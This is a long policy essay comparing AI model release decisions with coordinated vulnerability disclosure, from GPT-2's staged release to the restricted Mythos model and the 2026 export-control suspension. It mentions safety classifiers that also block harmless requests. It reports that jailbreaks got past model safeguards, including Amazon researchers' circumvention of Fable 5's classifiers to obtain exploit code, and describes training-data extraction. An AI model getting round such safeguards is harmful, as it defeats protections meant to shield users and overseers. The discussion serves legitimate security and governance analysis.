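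OpenAI had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. It monitored online forums and found some people discussing spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written any code. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the original announcement had prompted much of the early discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They acknowledged that they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The lack of visible misuse is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI was right to wait, since the most capable model wasn't publicly available for most of that time.

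The delay produced no equivalent of a patch. OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them written by a machine, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will correctly flag 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so people will have written about five out of six flagged articles.

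By November, the model was no longer unusual. OpenAI noted that others had released larger ones since August, but it kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The process took almost nine months, longer than the 216 days Google allowed for Spectre and Meltdown.

### The same precedent, the opposite conclusion

Researchers were divided from the start. In February, the online magazine The Gradient ran an appeal for OpenAI to publish the model, and in March it ran a defence of the decision to withhold the full version. The March article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that the only sustainable way to make progress in AI was to consider how people might misuse a model.

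The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in February to the phrase "responsible disclosure." It argued that disclosure in computer security leads to publication within a reasonable time, but OpenAI had given no date. It also argued that no vendor could fix society's susceptibility to fake news, and that the risks would grow as powerful institutions reproduced the work. EFF further complained that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing researchers, which produced headlines about a robot apocalypse and little evidence of how dangerous the model was.

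OpenAI partly answered this criticism by bringing in research partners in May and eventually publishing the model. But EFF was right that OpenAI had adopted the waiting period without the repair that usually justifies it. Other critics used the security field's arguments for publication.

In June 2019 a team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient that July, team member Rowan Zellers compared this approach to threat modelling, in which security researchers study the attacks an adversary might use. He thought a serious adversary could easily train its own model, since the largest Grover had cost only $35,000. He reported that Grover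 could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy.

Grover's team also held back its most powerful model at first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Zellers disliked having to do this, because checking everyone who applied for access took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. He wanted the whole field to agree on rules that would discourage people from publishing an attack without a defence.

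The claim that defenders needed the generator was only partly right. OpenAI's best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, and it outperformed a detector built on a GPT-2 model of similar capacity. It needed examples of GPT-2's writing, but a developer can publish examples without publishing weights. But Middlebury found that Grover was much worse at spotting GPT-2's text once GPT-2 had been trained further on extremist material. Defenders can't study that problem thoroughly with a fixed set of examples.

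In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. With colleagues, they argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that two students with no experience of language models had reproduced many of its results. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Like Zellers, they thought releasing the model would help people detect machine-written text. They also published their training data, which people were still downloading nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

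Gokaslan used software disclosure to criticise the length of OpenAI's delay. He told Shevlane and Dafoe, for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), that people who found a vulnerability often waited only about a month before publishing it. That figure was somewhat low, as CERT/CC allowed 45 days and Project Zero 90, but OpenAI's delay was much longer than all three periods.

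The students' work shows that a determined small team could reproduce GPT-2 within about six months, but not that withholding the model was pointless. They had adapted Grover's published code and received free computing, and an ordinary spammer might have had neither the skill nor the patience to do the same. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, but those people could also download the students' copy once it was public.

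Connor Leahy, another student, at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2, but decided against it after talking to other researchers. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that the field needed accepted norms before then. He doubted that this model was very dangerous, but withheld it to help establish a habit of restraint. Supporters of coordinated disclosure had rarely needed to ask for restraint on those grounds, because each embargo was meant to protect somebody from an existing flaw.

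Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, continued to favour openness but changed his reasons. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous. In September his team published CTRL, a model that lets users choose the style and subject of its text. It had 1.63 billion parameters (Keskar, McCann et al., *CTRL*, 2019), slightly more than the model OpenAI was still withholding. This time Socher accepted that people might misuse the model but thought this risk was a reason for openness. In *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, Salesforce compared CTRL to information security research tools, arguing that researchers need access to such tools to guard against misuse.

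Salesforce had also borrowed from the cautious side by first consulting outside experts, including some at the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil-society organisations. But its security argument was incomplete, because nobody had yet fixed the weaknesses that machine-written propaganda would exploit.

Five years later, OpenAI's fears looked exaggerated even to some of the people who had expressed them. Willison (2024) quoted a retrospective by Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement. Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically.

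### Agreeing in principle

The dispute persuaded many people that the field needed rules for publication. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been "a useful experiment" because it got people debating such rules. The Partnership began working on publication norms with OpenAI in June 2019. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommended, among other things, that researchers write about the possible harms of their work.

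In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) pointed out that researchers already published selectively, often leaving out data or code for practical or commercial reasons. They suggested deciding what to release, when, and to whom, instead of arguing about openness in general. They also asked who should make these decisions and who should pay for the process. A lab that decided alone could use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep valuable work to itself.

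*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested taking part of the release decision away from the developer and giving it to a neutral "staged release board", which would choose who got early access to a model. Auditors could then report embarrassing results without worrying that the developer would cut them off. This would have addressed the imbalance in OpenAI's agreement with its partners.

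Researchers seemed receptive to some kind of check. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the autumn of 2019, 524 people responded, about 17% of those contacted, and 59% of respondents agreed that machine-learning institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. People interested in ethics may have been more likely to answer, and supporting review in general is easier than accepting a reviewer's decision to hold back one's own paper.

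The field adopted some of the milder measures. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and the next year it replaced this requirement with a checklist. Neither measure set a date or condition for releasing a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found that staged releases still had no standard period. It also described how Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service in 2022 while preparing to publish the weights, which someone leaked after 12 days.

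That June the field had its closest equivalent to the public release of an exploit. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, trained a language model called GPT-4chan on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum known for racist and abusive messages. He let bots use it to post more than 30,000 messages on 4chan without telling readers that a machine had written them. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, which later blocked access to them.

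Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University wrote an open letter condemning Kilcher, and about 360 people signed it. Liang and Reich accepted that someone might have a good reason to train such a model, such as detecting abuse, but thought Kilcher's use of it was unreasonable and deserved censure. They also admitted that the AI community had no agreed norms for releasing models. They therefore had to state the standard in the same letter that condemned Kilcher for breaking it, whereas Microsoft, when it condemned Nightmare Eclipse, could point to an established practice that he had ignored.

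The signatories objected mainly to the unannounced bots, so the letter is poor evidence of what they thought about publishing weights. Kilcher treated the project as a prank and asked his critics for concrete examples of harm. He had his own audience and, like many people who published exploits, could continue without his critics' approval.

### Reporting flaws in models

Researchers who found flaws in other people's models adapted the norm more easily. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT reveal passages from its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. Several of them worked at Google, whose Project Zero security team had made 90 days a familiar deadline for disclosure.

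Jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, are harder to handle because one may work on several companies' models. In July 2023 Anthropic reported that biosecurity experts had spent about 150 hours testing whether its models could provide dangerous biological information. It proposed a process for developers to share information about such risks and how to reduce them. In April 2024 it briefed other developers before publishing a jailbreak that also worked on their models. Such advance briefings resemble a multi-vendor embargo in software and carry the same risk of leaks.

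*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed extending coordinated vulnerability disclosure beyond security. If a model for sorting job applications gives older people lower scores, a security team may reject a report of the problem because nobody has broken into anything, but the people affected would call it a flaw. Cattell and colleagues wanted developers to describe in more detail what each model was for, so that people reporting flaws could show where it fell short of that description. An independent panel would settle disputes about whether a report was valid.

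A panel is useful because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, a finder who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The finder may call that a flaw, while the developer considers the error rate acceptable. A missing check in a photo viewer rarely causes such disagreement, because a crafted picture either triggers the flaw or doesn't.

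*To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes a trial of this kind of reporting at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people tested OLMo, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the institute paid those who showed that the model's documentation gave a misleading picture of what it could do or how it might cause harm. The usual remedy was to correct the documentation, which helps people decide whether to use a model but doesn't stop someone from exploiting the model.

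*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard report forms, legal protection for testers, and a coordinating centre that would pass each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. The centre would do for models roughly what CERT/CC does for software.

Developers have been slower to invite these reports. OpenAI's bug bounty, which opened in April 2023, paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. A 2025 study of disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors found that 36% of the vendors offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Vendors usually accepted reports about stolen data or unauthorised access, which resemble familiar software flaws, but often excluded jailbreaks and false answers.

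The largest developers have since started paying for some jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a single method that would reliably defeat their safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential. There is a better reason for confidentiality here than in software bounties, where critics see it as payment for silence. A jailbreak that the developer has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The usual argument for publishing after a fix is weaker when many affected systems will never be fixed.

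Researchers have also begun to gain legal protection. In 2026 HackerOne published safe-harbour terms for AI research, which companies can adopt for tests of their models.

### Why restraint was harder to borrow

Someone who reports a flaw in a hosted model is in much the same position as the finder of the photo viewer's missing check. The developer can protect every customer at once by changing the model or its filters, so there is no patch gap. The developer also wants to know about the flaw, and the finder can publish if the developer does nothing. Both sides could use reporting channels, bounties and legal terms that already existed. The finder loses very little by waiting, since the paper still comes out a few months later and credits the finder.

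A developer holding back its own model has to find the danger, judge how serious it is and decide when to stop waiting. It bears the burden of the delay, while other people get most of the benefit. It may also have no fix to wait for. OpenAI could delay GPT-2 while its partners did research, but it couldn't say what result would make release safe, and a competitor could make the delay irrelevant at any time.

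Outsiders also push software vendors and AI developers in opposite directions. A finder who threatens to publish a flaw gives the vendor a reason to fix it. In 2019, the outsiders with the most power over OpenAI were those who could train a copy of GPT-2, and each copy they published gave OpenAI less reason to delay releasing its own.

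## Does giving a dangerous model to defenders first work?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave the model only to some of the people who maintain software, so that they could find those vulnerabilities and fix them. By contrast, OpenAI had nothing to repair while it held back GPT-2.

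### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, claims that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

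Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, and feared that some would be less careful. A draft it had leaked by mistake, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic also had no safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a weaker model first.

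Eleven launch partners got access: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for defence, on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model, after which partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent and $125 for every million they got back. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source organisations.

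Anthropic reported the flaws to maintainers through coordinated disclosure. For some unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known without revealing the details beforehand. It set itself a 90-day limit for publicly reporting what it had learned, but it gave no date for releasing the model and said it didn't plan to make it generally available. EFF had criticised OpenAI in 2019 for also giving no release date.

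The best evidence that early access can work comes from Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while the model was still restricted. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts this at roughly ten times the number found with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have looked harder the second time, so the new model may not account for the whole increase. Either way, an attacker who later got a similar model would have had 271 fewer vulnerabilities to exploit in an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

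By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

### Permission to warn other people

At first, partners couldn't share their findings outside the programme. Anthropic told reporters that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were taking part. But the same flaw often exists in many companies' systems, and a bank that found one in software also used by a hundred smaller banks couldn't freely tell them.

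In May, Anthropic began allowing partners to say that they belonged to Glasswing and to share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, as The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* explains.

Quartz reports that the change came amid pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The old rule had a better defense than he acknowledged, since embargoes are more likely to leak as more people join them. But a software embargo normally includes whoever has to write the patch, and the old terms might not have let a partner tell that person.

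### One model, two sets of safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards, was available only to Glasswing partners.

In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, and for most requests about biology and chemistry. An older, weaker model answers the requests they flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards altogether. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would also block harmless requests.

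Anthropic could offer the public most of a model's abilities and withhold the dangerous ones for as long as the classifiers blocking them worked, so defenders' head start in hacking could continue after the model's release. Software disclosure has no real equivalent. Someone who finds a flaw can leave the exploit out of the advisory, but anyone who knows where the flaw is can start writing an exploit.

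The US government doubted that the classifiers would hold. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model without an export licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

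The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that such a letter doesn't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* identifies the legal basis as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

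Officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models, including a rival's, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

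Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identified two theories of control in this dispute. A government can base restrictions on how much a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability. The second approach is easier to administer and lets the government act before the ability spreads, after which nobody can take it back. But nearly every advanced model has some ability that would qualify as dangerous. How much the model adds matters more for a policy of helping defenders first, because defenders gain no lead from an ability that attackers already have.

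The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders. Those who had used Mythos Preview could presumably go back to it, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted in Fortune (2026), and Anthropic described them as a set of US organisations. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that many allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems.

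The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked routine coding requests more often.

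In September OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme in which security professionals can apply for models with fewer safeguards, and it moved Glasswing's members into one of the tiers. This looks more like a licence than a head start, because an applicant whom Anthropic turns down may never get the full model, whereas everyone eventually gets the details under coordinated disclosure.

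### The Oracle's Gambit

To study how long a head start should last, Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game with three players: a lab, a defender and an attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, in which the lab first commits to keeping its new model from the attacker for a chosen number of weeks, and the other two players then respond.

With a window of zero weeks, the attacker and defender get the model at the same time, as in an ordinary public release. With a longer window, the defender gets the model immediately and the attacker has to use the previous one until the window closes. The lab can also withhold the model from both for the whole game, which the paper calls an embargo.

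The defender and attacker then race over the same few flaws for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, a player can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. About 11% of users then install the patch each week, so it takes nine weeks to reach everyone. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also try to work out an exploit from it. Each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, the damage is proportional to the share of users who still lack the patch.

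Each step except shipping, which always succeeds, has a weekly chance of success that rises with a better model. An attacker who has found a flaw has a 14% chance per week of turning it into an exploit with Claude Opus 4.6, and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. The average wait is one divided by the weekly chance, which is about seven weeks with Opus 4.6 and four with Mythos Preview. Adding up each side's average waits gives a rough idea of who finishes first. The table does this for a single flaw, using Landolt and colleagues' rates and ignoring the attacker's option of copying the patch.

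| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Average weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Average weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

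When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker typically finishes three weeks before the defender, and the patch then takes another nine weeks to reach every user. In the last row, which represents a head start for the defender, the defender ships the patch a week and a half before the attacker is ready.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete. But at the rates they use, the defender still finishes first with the two oldest models. The attacker first takes the lead with Opus 4.5, and that lead grows with Mythos Preview, which improved attackers' skills more than defenders'. A future model that was mainly better at writing and testing patches might be safer to release to everyone at once.

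The researchers solve the game backwards from the last week, finding each side's best move at every point. They score the result for the defender, mostly by the damage done, and subtract a penalty for every week the lab delays. They try every possible window and keep the one with the best total.

They found that the defender gains very little when both sides get better models together. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score improves from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is the damage from one week's attack on an unpatched flaw. They call this a Red Queen's race, meaning that both sides improve but neither gets ahead.

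If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker never gets beyond Opus 4.6, the defender's score improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26. A real head start is temporary, and the best length with two flaws is 24 weeks. That improves the defender's score by 3.48 compared with a public release and lowers attack frequency to 0.27, about where it was when both sides had GPT-4o.

### How far to trust the 168 days

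The length of the best window depends on how much the lab loses from each week of delay, which nobody outside the lab knows. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and settled on a loss of 0.05 a week, at which the best window is neither zero nor the whole game. At that rate, the lab loses 1.2 from a 24-week delay, well below the 3.48 the defender gains. A higher weekly loss shortens the best window. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. They say the model supports a strategy, not a precise duration.

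The success rates are also estimates, because nobody has measured how often an attacker with Mythos Preview turns a flaw into an exploit in a given week. To estimate them, the researchers gave test results and other evidence to a panel of five "experts", including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They then re-solved the game 150 times for each new model, varying the rates by about as much as the panel disagreed. Giving defenders some head start was best in 80% to 95% of these runs, with the highest figure for Mythos Preview. This is reassuring about small errors in the rates, but less so about mistakes that all five experts share, which seem likely when one model plays every part.

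The game also has at most three flaws, because the calculation grows too quickly with each one added, whereas Glasswing's partners found thousands. Adding a second flaw doubled the best window, but two points are a poor basis for guessing the best window for 1,000 flaws and the same few maintainers. The game's defender can also always see how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. Landolt and colleagues argue that this visibility doesn't create the benefit of a head start, since the defender also has it under a public release. They are probably right about the comparison, but without it, real defenders would make worse use of their time.

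The most important assumption is that the lab controls when the attacker gets the model. In the game, nobody leaks it, steals it or trains another like it. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that reportedly got into the restricted model days after launch. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had also gained access. Anthropic said the government never raised the alleged China-linked access with it. Neither report is firm evidence of a leak, but a programme that grows from about 50 organisations to about 200 has many more accounts to protect. Unlike knowledge of a secret flaw, access to a hosted model can at least be taken away once the developer notices the intruder.

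A developer that limits access to its own model has less control over when rivals build similar ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and some to release them without safeguards, according to *Policy Pulse*. A 168-day window would just about fit within the shorter estimate if it began that month. CEPA, a policy institute, published an argument that at least four others already had equal or nearly equal capabilities. The defenders' head start also depends on how soon open-weight models catch up.

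Suppose there is a 3% chance each week that a leak or a rival ends the head start. A 24-week head start then has about a 48% chance of lasting to the end, and defenders get about 17 weeks on average. The policy can still be useful, but defenders should fix the worst flaws first because they don't know how long they have. Competition also makes waiting more expensive for the lab, because its customers can go elsewhere. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to later work.

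A head start gives defenders no lead if a rival's model is already as good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a long-standing writer on security, calls Glasswing a fantastic piece of public relations and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Mozilla's results don't settle this because they compare Mythos Preview with Anthropic's own earlier model. Landolt and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. This suggests it had some lead over other models in April, at least in carrying out attacks, though it doesn't show how long that lead lasted.

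### Who is left out, and who decides?

The game has only one defender, and the lab gives it access first. Glasswing gave access first to a few dozen large organisations, and The Next Web reports that critics had been objecting to this for two months by the time the sharing rules changed.

If the photo viewer's vendor is a partner, it can find and patch the missing check, and everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. This is the best reply to the critics, because Apple, Google and Microsoft make software that most of the excluded organisations run. But if a small company outside the programme makes the viewer, probably nobody will look for the flaw. Its users are no worse off while attackers lack the model too, but they are in danger once the head start ends and attackers can search the code with it. A small hospital that wrote its own booking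 system is in the same position, because partners' patches won't cover that system.

Attackers can also study the patches themselves, which puts excluded users who install them late at risk. In Landolt and colleagues' calculations with two flaws, up to 54% of the attacker's exploits come from studying patches when users are slow to install them. That share falls to zero if everyone installs a patch within about two weeks.

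Anthropic addressed some of this by letting partners share findings, adding organisations and inviting open-source maintainers to apply. Quartz reported that US banks with access were already passing findings to community and regional banks. A partner's warning helps, but it covers only what the partner thought to look for, so the small company would still need the model to examine its own photo viewer.

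The choice of partners also raises a question of fairness. Levy complained in 2001 that anyone could buy early notice of flaws. Anthropic instead selected its first partners and gave them credits. But several of them do business with Anthropic or gain commercially from being included. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products to companies that had no access. Anthropic can reply that these are also the companies whose software and networks most needed checking. Both can be true, and an outsider can't easily tell whether commercial interest or security need decided a particular case.

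Someone other than the developer could choose who gets early access. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place to run such projects, and in 2021 academics proposed a neutral board for staged releases. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick trusted partners for early access.

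The suspension that followed ten days later counts against this solution. The Atlantic Council's analysis objects that the public has never seen the criteria, that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, and that the two sides negotiated the terms of release privately. It recommends published criteria, a written finding of broad and continuing harm, and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. Tech Policy Press reports that the department first relaxed the controls for a list of specific entities. Companies and allied governments not on the list had no more say than those Anthropic had left out in April. The government does at least answer to voters and courts. A senior White House official, quoted anonymously, also described the order as a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate.

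### When nobody writes the fix

A head start also achieves little if defenders find flaws but don't fix them. By November Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for anyone to check its claims. VulnCheck later examined Anthropic's published list and noted that Claude itself had scored the flaws' severity.

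The game's assumptions about patching are more optimistic. With Mythos Preview, a defender who has found a flaw has a 31% chance of writing a patch each week. If that chance is only 10%, to represent an overworked maintainer, the average time to ship a patch for one flaw rises from 10.2 weeks to 16.9. An attacker with the older model needs only 11.7 weeks, so the defender loses the race even if the head start never ends.

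Mozilla shows that this needn't happen. It has engineers who know Firefox well, and it can send updates directly to users. Even an unpatched finding can be useful if the owner of the affected system hears about it and can switch the system off. This is another reason to prefer the sharing terms Anthropic adopted in May to the original ones.

Landolt and colleagues also tested which abilities had the most effect on the defender's score, and found that testing and writing patches mattered more than anything the attacker does. If that holds outside the game, help for maintainers may do more good than a few extra weeks of secrecy. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Partners can spend some of the credits on drafting patches, though maintainers still have to check them.

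## How does releasing model weights differ from publishing a vulnerability?

Anthropic could switch Mythos 5 off in June 2026 because it had not published the weights. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer switch the model off everywhere, much as a finder who publishes a vulnerability can't take it back. In both cases, attackers and defenders get access at the same time, so it matters which side can do more with what was published.

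In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe, who had studied the GPT-2 dispute, proposed a framework for judging whether publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. They doubted that the arguments AI researchers had borrowed from computer security held for other kinds of knowledge. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out other benefits of open research, such as economic growth, so a publication that helps attackers more could still be worthwhile.

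### Who gains from a publication?

Publication does little harm if attackers would have discovered the same thing themselves or heard about it from one another. Another research group might also publish it first, but Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that possibility, because if everyone assumes that somebody else will publish soon, everyone publishes. They want each researcher to ask instead what the whole field should decide.

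Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. A working exploit for the photo viewer is almost all a thief needs, whereas a paper on a new training method is useless to someone without computers and engineers. The people who gain most are therefore those with enough skill to apply the knowledge but not enough to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone", and where it lies depends on what researchers publish. An insight helps experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't have paid to train the model.

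The same considerations apply to defenders, who may already know about the danger or be unable to act on a warning. A warning also helps them only if a defence exists. A small change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of a system's basic design, and some attacks overwhelm any protection. Finally, the defence has to reach everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but nobody can fix every door lock at once.

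Software bugs come out well on all this. Attackers may well find the bug themselves, a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. (Overworked maintainers have since made this look a little optimistic.)

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned that AI that imitates people exploits social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, taking advantage of people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect a fake voice, but a company would have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector.

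That conclusion depends heavily on what the AI does. Much of their argument concerned systems that generate text and speech. They also wrote that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale, and a bug-finding model attacks digital systems.

### A bug, a bug-finding model and a pathogen

The table applies the framework to three things that someone might publish.

| | A software bug | A model that finds software bugs | A model that helps make a pathogen |
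|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Probably, within months | Experts might not need it; most people would |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if there is an exploit | Fairly easily, with enough computing | Only with materials and laboratory skill |
| Does a defence exist? | A patch | A patch for each bug | A vaccine or treatment for some pathogens |
| How does the defence spread? | By software update | By software update | Person by person, after testing and manufacture |

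The first two columns are alike mainly because the defence is the same. A search that shows an attacker the photo viewer's missing check also shows the vendor what to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this kind of knowledge with a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Knowing how to make a virus may help a vaccine developer somewhat, but it doesn't guarantee a vaccine that works, and there is still none for HIV.

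A bug-finding model is also like a bug in that others will soon have it too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites July 2026 figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute also estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The figures for longer attacks come from only a handful of simulated networks, and the costs are based on advertised prices. Still, attackers who can't get the best model evidently don't have to wait long or pay much for a decent one.

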